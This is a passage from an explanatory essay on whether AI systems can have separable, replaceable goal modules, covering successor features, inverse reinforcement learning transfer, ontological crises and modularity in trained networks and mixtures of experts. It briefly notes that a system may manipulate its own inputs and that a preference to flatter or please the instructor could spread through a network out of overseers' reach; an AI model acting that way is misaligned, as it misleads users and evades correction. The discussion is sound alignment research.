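In *Orthogonality is expensive* (2023), Beren Millidge argues that an AI system with fully interchangeable parts is possible but usually a bad tradeoff. In the LessWrong version, he distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. Orthogonality in design means that someone could build a system for any goal, while orthogonality at runtime means that one system could switch between arbitrary goals while operating. Bostrom's thesis is about design, but a replaceable goal module requires orthogonality at runtime.

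A system that accepts any goal has to run a new search at every decision to find the actions that its current goal requires. If the hospital robot passes 20 junctions with three exits each, there are about 3.5 billion possible routes. Good search methods avoid examining most of them, but few real problems are as well structured as finding a route on a map.

A learned policy avoids the search by storing the answers. Training a network to go to the pharmacy is like putting a sign to the pharmacy at every junction, so that the robot only has to follow the signs. *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* calls this *amortised* optimisation, because the system does a large amount of computation once and reuses the result for all later decisions. But the signs don't help the robot reach the laboratory, because the planning that placed them depended on the destination. Nobody can change the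 goal without redoing the plan.

Learning a policy for one goal saves computation only if the system makes enough decisions for that goal. Suppose planning takes C units of computation per decision, reading a stored answer takes c, and learning the policy takes L. The learned policy uses less computation overall if the system makes more than L/(C − c) decisions for that goal. If C is 1,001, c is 1 and L is a million, the threshold is 1,000 decisions. A robot that goes to the pharmacy every day will soon pass it, while one that receives a new destination each morning may never do so.

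Millidge extends the argument to the world model. A system trained for only one reward neglects whatever doesn't affect that reward, just as the robot that surveyed the hospital for its pharmacy deliveries mapped the laundry only roughly. Nobody can later extract information the system never learned, so a world model that will serve any goal has to keep information that is useless for the present one. Bostrom had already noted a similar pressure on the goal itself, since an agent has reason to discard a part of its utility function that takes a lot of resources to store and is unlikely to make a difference.

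Even the categories in a world model can reflect preferences, which can let the model use fewer of them. A gardener who sorts plants into flowers and weeds needs two categories where a botanist might need three hundred. "Weed" mostly means that the gardener doesn't want the plant there, though it sounds like a description of the plant itself. The scheme works well until she decides to grow food for caterpillars. She now wants the nettles but still doesn't want the bindweed, and her model classes both as weeds. A new goal module could not fix this, because the world model doesn't distinguish between the two plants. Training all the parts of a system together encourages such shortcuts, since the training signal adjusts each part for the current goal and doesn't reward usefulness for other goals.

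Full separation is therefore one end of a range. Millidge thinks that both people and powerful neural networks fall somewhere in the middle, and that the important unknown is how steeply the disadvantages of separation increase as a system becomes more general. He doesn't estimate this, so his post shows that separation has disadvantages but not whether they would deter developers.

### The case for general planning

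The main reply to Millidge also follows from this calculation. The more varied the tasks, the fewer decisions the system makes for each goal, and the harder it is to justify training a separate policy for each. *Critiques of World Models* (2025) argues that the key to making decisions across very different kinds of task is the ability to simulate possible futures with a model of the world. A system that can do this needs some way to receive goals that are new to it.

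Large language models don't fit fully into either category. They use a learned function to produce each word, as an amortised system does, but they accept an enormous variety of instructions. A commenter on Millidge's post suggested that they can pursue any goal that is plausible given their training data, which means roughly any goal a person might have. The commenter guessed that some of this flexibility would remain after later training for reward. This flexibility is a limited but useful kind of runtime orthogonality.

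However, varied tasks favour separating only the goals that vary. A system that writes a discharge letter in the morning and plans a rota in the afternoon needs to take the task as an input. A preference that applies to both tasks, such as pleasing whoever gave the instruction, never has to change, so training can spread it through the whole system without penalty. These constant preferences are the ones an overseer would most want kept separate.

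### Building a goal module and finding one

A designer can decide in advance what each module should represent, but labeling the modules doesn't ensure that they learn it. Suppose a company automates the first trader's stall with one module for the chance of rain and another for the value of sales, and trains them together only to match her choices. The second trader's figures reproduce those choices perfectly, so training could settle on them, with 0.2 labeled as the probability of rain. Nobody would notice until a new owner took over the stall and installed a new goal module with the original values of 10 for umbrellas and 6 for sunglasses. The system would then value umbrellas at 2 and sunglasses at 4.8, and load the sunglasses, although umbrellas are still the better choice. Training the forecasting module separately on weather records would prevent this, because its numbers would then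 have a meaning that doesn't depend on the trader's choices.

If a finished system wasn't built this way, the same records can show whether an internal number is a good forecast, but only after someone has found that number. Behaviour alone can't show how to divide a system into knowledge and goals, so researchers who want to find and replace a trained agent's goal look inside the network, where they have evidence that Savage's observer and the porter's observer lacked. The search can still fail, because the network may not store its goal separately. An engineer who studied the robot's signs could work out that they all lead to the pharmacy. To send the robot to the laboratory instead, she would have to change the signs at one junction after another, because the destination isn't written down anywhere else.

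## When does a goal carry over to a new task or world model?

A separate goal module is only useful if it keeps working when other things change. The hospital robot might get a new destination in the same building, or keep its destination while builders move the doors. It might also replace its whole way of describing the building, so that the new description no longer contains the terms of the old goal. Most of what researchers know about the first two changes comes from *reinforcement learning*, in which a system learns by trial and error from numerical scores.

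At each step the system is in some state s, takes an action a and receives a *reward*, a number r. A *discount factor* γ between 0 and 1 makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 is worth 9 after one step and 8.1 after two. The system looks for the policy with the highest expected discounted total. The reward function acts as the goal, while the *dynamics*, the rule for which state follows each action, belong to the world model. Many systems learn only the *value* of each action, the discounted total they expect from taking it and then following a given policy. These values depend on both the goal and the dynamics, so the system must relearn them when the goal changes.

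### Successor features

Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016), in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning*, found a way to split the value in two. They describe each step by a short list of features φ, and assume that the reward is a weighted sum of them, r = φ · w. For the hospital robot, the first feature could be 1 whenever it arrives at the pharmacy, and the second could be 1 whenever it arrives at the laboratory. The value of an action is then

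Q(s, a) = ψ(s, a) · w

The *successor features* ψ give the expected discounted total of each feature if the robot takes action a and then follows a policy it has already learned. The weights w encode the goal and can be changed without changing ψ.

Suppose the robot is at a junction and has stored ψ for going left and going right:

| Goal | Left, ψ = (0.9, 0.1) | Right, ψ = (0.2, 0.8) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
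| Pharmacy, w = (1, 0) | 0.9 | 0.2 | left |
| Laboratory, w = (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.8 | right |
| Avoid both, w = (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | tie |

The robot handles the first two goals without any new learning. For the third, waiting at the junction would score 0, but the robot doesn't evaluate that option because no stored policy waits. A planner with a full world model could have simulated waiting, whereas ψ predicts only what happens when the robot follows policies it learned for earlier goals.

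With several stored policies, the robot scores each action under all of them and takes the action with the highest score. Barreto and colleagues proved that, if the stored values are exact, this does at least as well as any single stored policy. They also proved a limit on how far it can fall short of the best possible policy:

loss ≤ 2/(1 − γ) × (φ_max × d + ε)

Here d is the distance from the new w to the nearest w the system has already solved, φ_max is the largest possible size of the features, and ε is the largest error in the estimated values. With γ = 0.9, the first factor is 20. The avoid-both goal is about 2.24 away from each of the old goals, so with φ_max = 1 and no errors, the theorem's upper bound on the loss is about 45, although the actual loss is 1. The bound is informative only for goals very close to an old one.

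In experiments, transfer worked better than the bound guaranteed. In one test, a simulated agent collected objects in four rooms through 250 tasks, and the rewards for three classes of object changed with each task. With successor features, the agent's average return was more than double that of a rival method that also reused old policies. In another test, a robotic arm trained to reach four target positions also improved at reaching eight others. But its features were the distances to all twelve targets, so the designers had already supplied the features needed to express the unseen goals. A later paper, *Transfer in Deep Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Features and Generalised Policy Improvement* (2018), extended the guarantees to rewards that cannot be written exactly as a weighted sum of the features.

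All of this assumes the dynamics stay the same. If builders swap the pharmacy and the laboratory, w is still correct but ψ is wrong.

### Rewards that contain facts about the old world

The opposite case keeps the goal and changes the dynamics. The goal should carry over easily if someone wrote the reward by hand in terms of destinations. This is harder if the system learned the reward by watching an expert, which is called *inverse reinforcement learning*. Many rewards fit the same behaviour, even if researchers assume that the expert chooses better actions more often.

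A robot that gets a reward only on delivery may wander for a long time before it learns anything, so trainers add rewards for progress, which is called *reward shaping*. In *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) worked out which rewards can be added without changing the best policy. If every state s has a number Φ(s), called its potential, trainers can safely add γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′, where γ is the discount factor.

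For example, let room A have potential 0 and room B potential 10, with γ = 0.9. Moving from A to B adds 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 to the reward. Moving back subtracts 10, which is discounted to 9 because it happens one step later, so the robot gains nothing by going back and forth. Along any endless path, the discounted additions cancel except for the negative of the starting state's potential, which no later choice can affect. Ng and colleagues also proved that no other kind of addition is guaranteed to preserve the best policy unless the trainer knows more about the environment.

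An observer therefore can't tell a shaped reward from the original. Suppose the observer learns a reward for each pair of state and action, including the 9 that shaping adds for going through the door in room A. Builders then change the door so that it leads to room C, which has potential 0. Correct shaping would now add nothing, but the learned reward still includes the 9, so the robot may keep using the door for no good reason. The apparent goal module contained a fact about the old building, much as the robot's map had contained battery figures.

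### Learning a reward that transfers

Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) tried to keep such facts out with AIRL, the method in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. AIRL trains one network to tell the expert's moves from the learner's, while the learner tries to make them indistinguishable. The network's score for a move has the form g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s). The h terms can absorb the shaping, and the researchers keep g, which depends only on the current state, as the reward.

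Their theorem requires that the true reward also depend only on the state, and that every state be *linked* to every other. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if a chain of such links connects them. If room A has doors to both B and C, a learned reward for being in A can't change with the door the robot chooses, so B and C must have the same potential. Because all states are linked, they all have the same potential, and the learned reward differs from the true one only by a constant. If every move on a tiled floor is between a black tile and a white one, black and white tiles are never linked, but letting the robot stand still links them.

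In small random worlds with 16 states, a reward learned from states alone matched the true reward and gave the best possible behaviour after the dynamics changed. A reward learned from states and actions did little better than random movement. In a maze whose wall had moved, only the state-only version of adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL) reached the goal consistently, because the alternatives had learned to favour the old path, now blocked. In the hardest test, a simulated four-legged "ant" was trained to run, then two of its legs were disabled. With the AIRL reward, it learned to crawl and scored 130.3, compared with −58.8 for a copied policy and 315.5 for training on the true reward.

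When the task and environment stayed the same, AIRL did worse with a reward that depended only on the state. It scored 891.9 on a standard running task, compared with 1,839.8 with an unrestricted reward. A state-only reward also can't penalize an action itself, such as sounding a horn on the ward, unless the state records that the horn has sounded.

Zhang, Zhou and Zhou (2024), in *On Reward Transferability in Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, report that other researchers found the linking condition too idealised and the proof unclear. Zhang et al. replace the condition with rank(P − I) = |S| − 1, for discount factors close to 1. P is the table of probabilities that the expert moves from each state to each other state, I is the identity matrix and |S| is the number of states. In effect, there must not be two or more separate regions that the expert can never leave once it enters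 them. They argue that large random environments almost always meet this condition, and that AIRL's failures in practice come from the learning algorithms used with it.

However, a two-state example in *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) seems to be a counterexample to both conditions. Whatever the expert does, it lands in state 0 with probability 0.75 and in state 1 otherwise, so an expert that wants to be in state 1 behaves exactly like one that wants to avoid it. Yet the two states are linked, and P passes the rank test. The argument about the doors works when each action leads to one definite state, but not when the outcome is random.

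Watching experts pursue the same goal in two different worlds can help identify the reward. *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gave a condition under which two worlds are enough. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour show that this can still fail with imperfect data. In their second world, one action has a very slight effect. That satisfies the condition, but the reversed reward, which penalises state 1 instead of rewarding it, still fits both experts almost perfectly. In a third world, where the system could choose to stay in state 1, the reversed reward makes it leave.

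The rewards that fit one world can be pictured as a line, and those that fit two worlds as the point where their lines cross. If the worlds are much alike, the lines are nearly parallel, and a small error moves the crossing point a long way. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that the loss in a new world is at most a constant times the error in fitting the experts, divided by sin²(θ/2), where θ measures the angle between the worlds. This division multiplies the error by 4 at 60 degrees and by about 365 at 6 degrees. They tested this on a simulated grid with wind from two directions. Stronger winds made the two worlds differ more, and the learned reward then worked better under a third wind. With only one expert, they could guarantee transfer only to similar worlds, and they note that the constants tend to be large.

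Transfer is harder still for rewards that depend on where an action leads. Suppose a door leads to the pharmacy half the time and to the laboratory otherwise. A reward of 10 for the pharmacy and 0 for the laboratory gives the same average as 5 for each, so the expert behaves the same way under both. If the door later leads only to the laboratory, using it earns 0 under the first reward and 5 under the second, so the best choice may differ. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) proves that when data can't distinguish such rewards, any change in the dynamics removes the guarantee of an optimal policy.

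Since demonstrations are expensive, one practical response is to choose carefully which worlds to watch the expert in. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents algorithms that choose from a fixed set of worlds. It claims the first guarantees on how many demonstrations these algorithms need to learn a transferable reward.

### Ontological crises

These results assume that the old and new worlds have the same list of states. But a system that improves its world model may replace that list. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, calls the resulting problem an *ontological crisis*, where an ontology is the set of states and things that a model contains. His example is a system whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature, which its model defines by the movement of atoms. If the system adopts quantum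 physics, its new model may not contain atoms as clearly defined objects, so the goal would have nothing to refer to.

A designer could avoid the crisis by defining the goal in terms of the system's own inputs, which stay the same when the model changes. De Blanc rejects this because people care about effects in the world, and a system may find ways to manipulate its inputs.

He proposes instead to translate the goal. For each state in the new model, a map gives the probability that it corresponds to each state in the old one. The new state's utility is the average of the old utilities, weighted by those probabilities. A second map translates old states into new ones. The computer searches for the pair of maps with which each model best reproduces the other's predictions. To test a pair, it translates a new state into old terms, uses the old model to predict the result of an action, translates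 that result back, and compares it with the new model's prediction. It also compares the sensor readings that each model predicts.

De Blanc tested this on a system whose world model is a corridor of four cells and whose goal is to stand at the right-hand end. The new model has five cells. The best of ten searches matched each end with the old end on the same side, the second cell with the old second, and the fourth with the old third. It split the middle cell about equally between the two old inner cells. The right-hand end kept its utility of 1 and every other cell got 0, as most people would expect.

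That goal was easy to translate because the system's sensors detect when it is at either end. Suppose the goal had been to stand in the third cell. The same map would give the new fourth cell a utility of 1 and the middle cell about 0.5. This is right if the owner wanted the system one step from the right-hand end, but wrong if she wanted it two steps from the left-hand end. In the old model, both wishes pick out the third cell, so comparing the two models can't show which one she had.

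De Blanc describes the method as ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. It covers only models with a finite number of states and assumes that the system's sensors and motors don't change. The method also starts from a goal a programmer wrote in terms of a model she understood. He points out that people may not understand a model a system learned from experience, in which case there may be no clear goal to translate.

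### The syntax and semantics of goals

*The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) offers vocabulary for what should carry over to a new task or world model. It borrows the linguistic distinction between syntax, the form of an expression, and semantics, its meaning. In reinforcement learning, a goal's syntax is its reward numbers and its semantics is the order in which it ranks policies, so a reward of 7 means nothing on its own. Reward shaping changes the numbers but preserves the ranking, at least while the dynamics stay the same.

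Two ways of stating a goal can differ in usefulness even when they mean the same thing. Abel and Ho compare the goal of eating out less with the nearly equivalent goal of cooking at home more. The second is probably easier to plan for, because it is simpler to think of one dish to cook than of all the restaurants to avoid.

Some goals can't be expressed in a given syntax. Abel and Ho cite a 2021 theorem that, in any finite environment, some division of policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones fits no reward that depends only on the current state and action. Suppose the hospital robot passes two junctions and should keep to the same side at both, either left or right. Its four possible policies are LL, RR, LR and RL. LL and RR together have the same total value as LR and RL, because both sums contain the same four rewards, so LL and RR can't both score higher than LR and RL. If the state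 also recorded the robot's choice at the first junction, a suitable reward would be easy to write. Whether a goal module can express a goal therefore depends partly on what the world model tracks.

World models can also differ in form without affecting the ranking. Abel and Ho point out that a driver's mental map can leave out cycle paths because they never change the best route for a car. But the smaller map works only for the goal it was made for, like the map the pharmacy robot made for itself.

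Their definition of meaning has a similar limit, because a ranking of policies covers only the states of one world. In the four-cell corridor, "one step from the right-hand end" and "two steps from the left-hand end" rank every policy identically, so by this definition they are the same goal. If a fifth cell is added, they become different goals. Choosing which one to carry over requires information about how the owner would rank policies in the longer corridor, which the original goal module does not contain.

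## Do trained networks form modules on their own?

Training usually gives different parts of a network different functions, but it rarely produces parts that people can cleanly remove or reuse. The clearest exceptions are networks whose designers encouraged separation. This matters for separating goals as well as knowledge. If a large model contains a goal module, nobody designed it, so researchers first need a way to tell whether a network has modules.

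### Counting connections

The most common test looks at wiring. It divides a network into groups and compares the connections inside the groups with the number that chance would produce. The physicist Mark Newman's version of this score, Q, is

Q = sum over groups of [ L/m − (d/2m)² ]

Here m is the number of links in the network, L is the number of links inside a group, and d is the number of link ends attached to the group's members. The first term is the share of all links that are inside the group. The second is roughly the share that would be there if someone cut every link in half and joined the ends at random.

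Suppose a network has six units. A, B and C form one triangle of links, D, E and F form another, and a single link joins C to D. That makes seven links with fourteen ends, seven of those ends in each triangle.

| Grouping | Links inside each group | Q |
|---|---|---|
| ABC and DEF | 3 | 2 × (3/7 − 1/4) = 0.36 |
| ABD and CEF | 1 | 2 × (1/7 − 1/4) = −0.21 |
| All six together | 7 | 1 − 1 = 0 |

Researchers search for the grouping with the highest Q, then compare that Q with the best score for randomly wired networks, because even random wiring contains a few clumps.

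Q is a reasonable measure of what Simon meant by near-decomposability, but it is awkward to apply to neural networks because their connections have positive or negative strengths, and researchers have to choose a rule for turning these into links. Suppose two units always have the same activation x, and a third unit receives input from one with a weight of 2 and from the other with a weight of −2. The third unit receives 2x − 2x = 0, so it gets no information from the other two, even though a wiring diagram would show strong links to both.

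Dense wiring also doesn't show that a group has a single function. Units A, B and C might recognise wheelchairs in some images and read door numbers in others, or they might do half of a job that D, E and F complete. Measuring shared information instead of wiring can also mislead, because two parts that never communicate can share a great deal of information if each keeps enough detail to reconstruct the same input. A high Q is therefore a good reason to look for a function, but researchers still have to identify it.

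### Changing goals and costly connections

Living things are full of modules. In *Evolution of Modularity*, alignment researcher John Wentworth points out that changing particular genes can turn a fly's antennae into legs, and that parts of proteins keep their function when fused to other proteins. In simulated evolution, a computer starts with a population of random designs, then repeatedly scores them and copies the best ones with small random changes. This usually produces designs with tangled connections rather than separate modules. Wentworth asks what biological evolution does differently.

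Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon had suggested in 2005 that modules might evolve because natural environments keep changing in ways that leave many of the sub-problems the same. They tested this on logic circuits and on very small neural networks. The networks received an image four pixels wide and two high, and had to recognise certain patterns in its left and right halves. When the goal was always to report whether both halves contained a pattern, the evolved networks had no clear modules. When the goal switched every few generations between "both halves" and "either half", the networks evolved one group of units for each half and a small final part that combined the two answers, which was the only part that had to change when the goal did.

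A network like that adapts quickly because evolution has fewer combinations to search. If a network has twenty on/off settings, there are about a million combinations to try when any of them might need changing, but only four when just two could matter. *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure* (Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues, 2009) later reduced the process to a model simple enough to solve with equations, which suggested a mechanism for this speed-up.

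Modules can also form when the goal never changes. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, used the same kind of eight-pixel task with a fixed goal. One set of simulations selected networks only for performance, and the other for both performance and having few connections. The second set produced significantly more modular networks. When the researchers then switched the goal once, these networks also adapted faster. *The elements of flexibility for task-performing systems* (2022), a review, reports one comparison in which the modular networks needed 12 generations to adapt and the others 222.

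The two explanations can work together. A network can't benefit from being easy to adapt until it is at least slightly modular, so changing goals don't explain how modularity first arises. *The evolutionary origins of modularity* suggests that a penalty on connections might produce this initial modularity, after which changing goals could favour more of it.

### The AI Safety Camp project

In 2022 a team at AI Safety Camp, a research programme on AI risk, studied Wentworth's question with him as mentor. *Selection Theorems* (CallumMcDougall, 2022) collects the team's posts on how to measure modularity and what causes it. The team hoped that knowing which conditions produce modules would let researchers arrange for an AI system's goal to form in one.

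The project first tried to repeat Kashtan and Alon's experiment with neural networks, and mostly failed. The networks stayed non-modular whether the goal was fixed or changing, across a wide range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection methods. The team hadn't copied the original procedure exactly and hadn't tried the logic circuits, but a general effect should have appeared despite such small differences. Other researchers had already had mixed results. *Neural Modularity Helps Organisms Evolve to Learn New Skills* notes that the effect appears only at certain rates of change and may not appear in other types of network.

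The team tentatively suggested that switching repeatedly between the same two goals rewards networks for handling that one switch. A tangled network might happen to contain a single connection that turns "and" into "or", which would let it adapt even faster than a modular one. Clune and colleagues had switched the goal only once, after the networks had evolved, so evolution could not have favored such shortcuts. The team proposed drawing each new goal from a large set with the same sub-problems and never repeating one. It also acknowledged that its simulations might have been unable to find the modular designs.

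Defining a modular change of goal was also difficult. The team called a change modular if some network could do well on the first goal, another could do well on the second, and the two differed only inside one module. A commenter objected that any two goals would meet this definition, because networks often need only about a tenth of their weights, and one could rewrite that tenth and leave the rest unchanged. The team accepted the objection.

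The team only sketched the experiment most relevant to goal modules. It would train a simulated agent to move around a small world where its objective kept changing but the navigation skills it needed stayed the same. A penalty on connections could add pressure to separate the two. The agent might then store its current objective in a distinct place, much like the hospital robot's destination field. The team also considered finding a weak system's goal, freezing those weights, and training the rest to become more capable, but highly doubted this would work. Even the first experiment would separate only the changing objective, not any constant preferences.

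### Groups inside ordinary trained networks

Engineers rarely evolve networks now, and ordinary training seems to produce some grouping without special encouragement. In *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, Daniel Filan and colleagues (2021) measured this grouping with the normalised cut instead of Q. For each group, this score divides the number of links leaving the group by the number of link ends in it, then adds up the results. A lower score means cleaner groups. In the six-unit example, splitting the network into its two triangles gives 1/7 + 1/7 = 0.29, while the mixed grouping gives 5/7 + 5/7 = 1.43.

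Filan and colleagues found that trained networks were typically easier to divide into groups of neurons than untrained ones. They were often also easier to divide than networks with the same weights randomly rearranged, so training had done more than make a few weights large. These findings describe how the neurons are connected and don't show what each group does.

Csordás and colleagues, whose 2021 study found little reuse of sub-networks, started from function instead. In *Are Neural Nets Modular?*, they froze a trained network and looked for the smallest set of weights that could still perform one sub-task. They did this by training a *mask*, a list of on/off switches, one for each weight. They then checked whether different sub-tasks used different weights, and whether the same sub-task used the same weights each time.

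The networks did specialise to some extent, but one experiment showed a lack of reuse. A network received two pairs of numbers and had to add whichever pair it was told to. Adding is the same operation for both pairs, but the network learned largely separate weights for each. It was as if the hospital robot kept one map for morning deliveries and another for the afternoon. A technician who deleted a closed corridor from the morning map would leave the afternoon map uncorrected.

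Salatiello's (2026) review, *Modularity is the Bedrock of Natural and Artificial Intelligence*, cites later findings that training one network on several tasks promotes modularity, and connects them with Kashtan and Alon's result. Training on varied tasks may therefore partly achieve what the AI Safety Camp team wanted from changing goals, although specialising by task is a weaker property than reusing a skill across tasks.

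More recent methods allow a unit or weight to belong to more than one group. Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq (a member of the AI Safety Camp team) and colleagues proposed one in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (2025). It rewrites a network's weights as a sum of several complete sets of weights, each meant to capture one mechanism. A weight of 5 might be 3 from one mechanism and 2 from another. The method looks for simple sets, only a few of which are needed for any given input. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025) made the search more stable and reduced the computation it requires. Both papers relied on small test networks whose mechanisms the researchers already knew. This is a sensible way to check a method, but it provides little evidence about the modules in a large language model.

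### What ordinary experts specialise in

A mixture of experts seems a promising place to look for modules because its designers have already divided parts of the network into separate units, called experts. But researchers have disagreed about what the experts learn to do. Some have reported experts that specialize in broad subjects such as biology, and others have reported experts that specialize in surface features such as punctuation.

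Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026), in *The Expert Strikes Back*, argue that both descriptions are incomplete and that most experts specialise in something narrower than a subject. They gave a language model 20 passages in which one expert had a large effect and asked it to describe the expert's role in one sentence. The same model then had to use the description to tell passages that activated the expert from passages that activated its neighbours. Most descriptions scored above 0.8, where 1 is perfect.

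One expert closed brackets in LaTeX, a language for typesetting mathematics. Another continued chemical names, and a third handled the provinces, counties and districts of Iran. But a few resembled subject specialists, including one that worked mostly on patents and legal text. In the late layers, where an expert's effect on the next word is easiest to read, the researchers found much more specialisation when they sorted words into 5,000 narrow categories than when they used 10 broad ones.

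To test their descriptions of what the experts do, the researchers used the descriptions alone to write new sentences. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", the relevant expert should become active at the second "the" and make "room" more likely. They tested 30 experts from one model with 20 sentences each. Usually the expert was the largest contributor in its layer to the expected word, or among the eight largest. On sentences written for other experts, the router left it out in 80 per cent of cases. This is below the 87.5 per cent expected for an expert picked at random, since the model uses 8 of its 64 experts for each word. The better evidence is that the router reliably chose each expert for its own sentences.

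These results are encouraging for identifying what each expert does. Herbst and colleagues also found that individual units inside experts were more likely to represent a single concept than units in ordinary networks, and that this advantage grew as models used a smaller fraction of their experts at once. But the researchers measured what each expert contributed during normal operation and didn't remove any. They recommend deletion tests before anyone relies on the descriptions. Removing a subject by deleting experts is likely to be difficult. If one expert closes brackets and another continues chemical names, then answering a single chemistry question takes a large and changing set of experts, and no small group contains the model's knowledge of chemistry.

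### EMO

*EMO* (Wang, Bhagia and Min, 2026) confirmed this for a standard mixture of experts with 128 experts in each layer, 8 of which are used for each word. Keeping only the 32 experts most relevant to a subject lowered the model's scores on exam questions by about 10 percentage points, and keeping only 16 lowered them by about 15. When the researchers grouped words by the experts that handled them, they got categories like prepositions, proper names and definite articles, so the words of one document were scattered across the whole network. Herbst and colleagues describe experts with more specific tasks than these, perhaps partly because they looked at what experts add to the output as well as which words reach them. In both accounts, ordinary experts don't correspond to subjects.

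EMO changes one rule of training, the ordinary rule that the router selects experts for each word separately. EMO's router first averages each expert's score over a whole document, forms a pool of the experts with the highest averages, and then selects eight from that pool for each word. A medical article might get one pool and a film review another. The method relies only on the words of one document tending to be about the same thing, without subject labels, so experts that often share a pool come to specialise together.

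Two details made this work. Mixtures of experts normally include a penalty that stops a few experts from doing everything. Developers often calculate this penalty over a handful of documents at a time, which pushes each document to use many experts. EMO needs the opposite, so the researchers calculated the penalty over a much larger batch. They also randomly varied the pool size between documents. In a smaller trial with pools fixed at 32 experts, the model did best with about 32 experts and got worse when it could use all of them.

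The full model has 14 billion weights, uses about a billion of them for each word, and trained on a trillion words and word fragments. To shrink it for a particular subject, the researchers ran a few sample questions through it, ranked the experts by how strongly the router favoured them, and deleted all but the highest-ranked. Even one sample was enough to choose a good set if it included some worked examples. The table shows the percentage of questions the models answered correctly, without further training, on three benchmarks: MMLU (multiple-choice exam questions), MMLU-Pro (a harder version) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

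| Experts kept in each layer | MMLU | MMLU-Pro | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 128 (all) | 42.8 | 18.5 | 12.0 |
| 64 | 42.5 | 18.2 | 11.0 |
| 32 | 41.4 | 17.6 | 11.7 |
| 16 | 39.9 | 16.6 | 12.2 |
| 8 | 36.1 | 14.7 | 6.9 |

When each model kept a quarter of its experts, EMO lost about one point on the exam questions and the standard model lost ten. These scores are low for 2026, and guessing would get 25 per cent on MMLU, so nobody knows yet whether the pattern holds in a model with much more knowledge. The modular training may also lower performance slightly. Wang and colleagues describe the full EMO model as matching the standard one, but it scored 0.8 to 1.9 points lower on four of their five sets of tests.

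Deleting experts did more harm when the questions had no particular subject. On MMLU's miscellaneous category, which the table's averages exclude, cut-down versions of an EMO model did worse than models of the same size trained from scratch. The researchers take this as a sign that the model's abilities are localised. That seems fair, because if every part of the model could do everything, the harm would not depend on the subject.

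The researchers also found that modularity can be added late in training. They took a standard model that had already trained on a trillion words and word fragments and applied the document rule only to a final 50 billion. With 32 experts kept, it scored 38.8 on MMLU, compared with 41.4 for the model that followed the rule from the start. The standard model would score about 32 after its ten-point drop. A short period of extra training therefore recovered most of the benefit, which matters to developers who already have an expensive model.

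EMO comes close to giving a language model knowledge modules that nobody had to define. The experiment showed that a model can answer medical questions without most of its other experts. It didn't test whether deleting the medical experts would leave the model ignorant of medicine, and other experts may hold copies of the same facts, as in the addition experiment. Wang and colleagues suggest switching off groups of experts to keep gambling content out of products for children, or to restrict biomedical knowledge that people could misuse. Both uses require that switching off the experts removes the knowledge from the whole model, and developers may do better to assign a subject to chosen weights in advance.

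The document rule also does little to isolate constant preferences, such as a tendency to flatter the reader, because it separates only what differs between documents. EMO could easily store such tendencies in the one expert per layer that is active for every word, or in the parts of the network outside the experts, which are also always active.

### Do modules share a data format?

Thane Ruthenis argues in *Internal Interfaces Are a High-Priority Interpretability Target* that the messages between a network's modules might be easier to understand, even if the modules themselves are hard to outline. He imagines a customer who orders sculptures from an artist. If there are only a few possible sculptures, the two can number them, but "1" has to mean the same sculpture every time. If there are millions, they need a structured order that gives the number of figures, the height of each one and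 the expression on its face. Anyone who learned the format could then read every order, including orders for sculptures not yet made.

Ruthenis expects the same to happen inside a network. If one part specialises in modelling the world and another in planning, training should settle on a consistent format for the messages between them. Researchers who decoded this format could read the planner's requests without working out how the planner functions, and altering a message would have fewer side effects than altering weights. He is most hopeful about the world model because many other parts have to draw on it, so he thinks that all of its contents must follow one format. He doesn't expect a consistent format everywhere, because the simpler learned habits that he thinks also guide behaviour might each read the world model in their own way.

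The argument is plausible, but it has no experiments behind it and assumes from the start that the network has specialised parts. One commenter, who had spent five years reading the code of the database program MySQL, doubted that assumption. A central function in MySQL is more than 1,500 lines long and refers to hundreds of variables. The commenter thought this was the result of twenty years of optimisation that always took the easiest available shortcut, and that training would likewise connect any unit in a network directly to any other that held useful information. Another commenter replied that the function's own comments divide it into five phases, and that each of its conditions depends on only a handful of the variables. The reply shows that a system can be modular without tidy boundaries. But networks have no comments, and the reply doesn't show that an outsider could find the phases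 without them.

The design of language models gives the hypothesis some support. Each layer adds its output to a running list of numbers for each word, and later layers read from that list. Because every part uses the same list, there is some pressure toward a common format, but sharing the list doesn't guarantee one. Researchers can translate the list into words at any layer by treating it as though it came from the last one, but Herbst and colleagues note that the results are noisy and inaccurate in early layers. Either the format changes between layers, or the early layers add information about something other than the next word.

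EMO provides a more direct test, although that wasn't its purpose. It removed 32 experts from each layer, trained them further as a separate model, and put them back. The complete model improved, so the parts that had stayed behind could still work with the retrained ones. It didn't do as well as the retrained experts had done by themselves, which suggests that some of what they learned no longer fitted the rest. All the parts had also already learned to work together in the same network, which experts from two different networks would not have done.

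## Can training confine knowledge to a removable module?

Developers can choose before training which weights will hold a model's knowledge of a subject, then delete those weights afterwards. Experiments since 2024 suggest that this works fairly well in small and medium-sized models, even when many of the relevant texts are unlabelled. There is much less evidence about confining behaviour, or about whether the separation survives the later training that turns a language model into a product.

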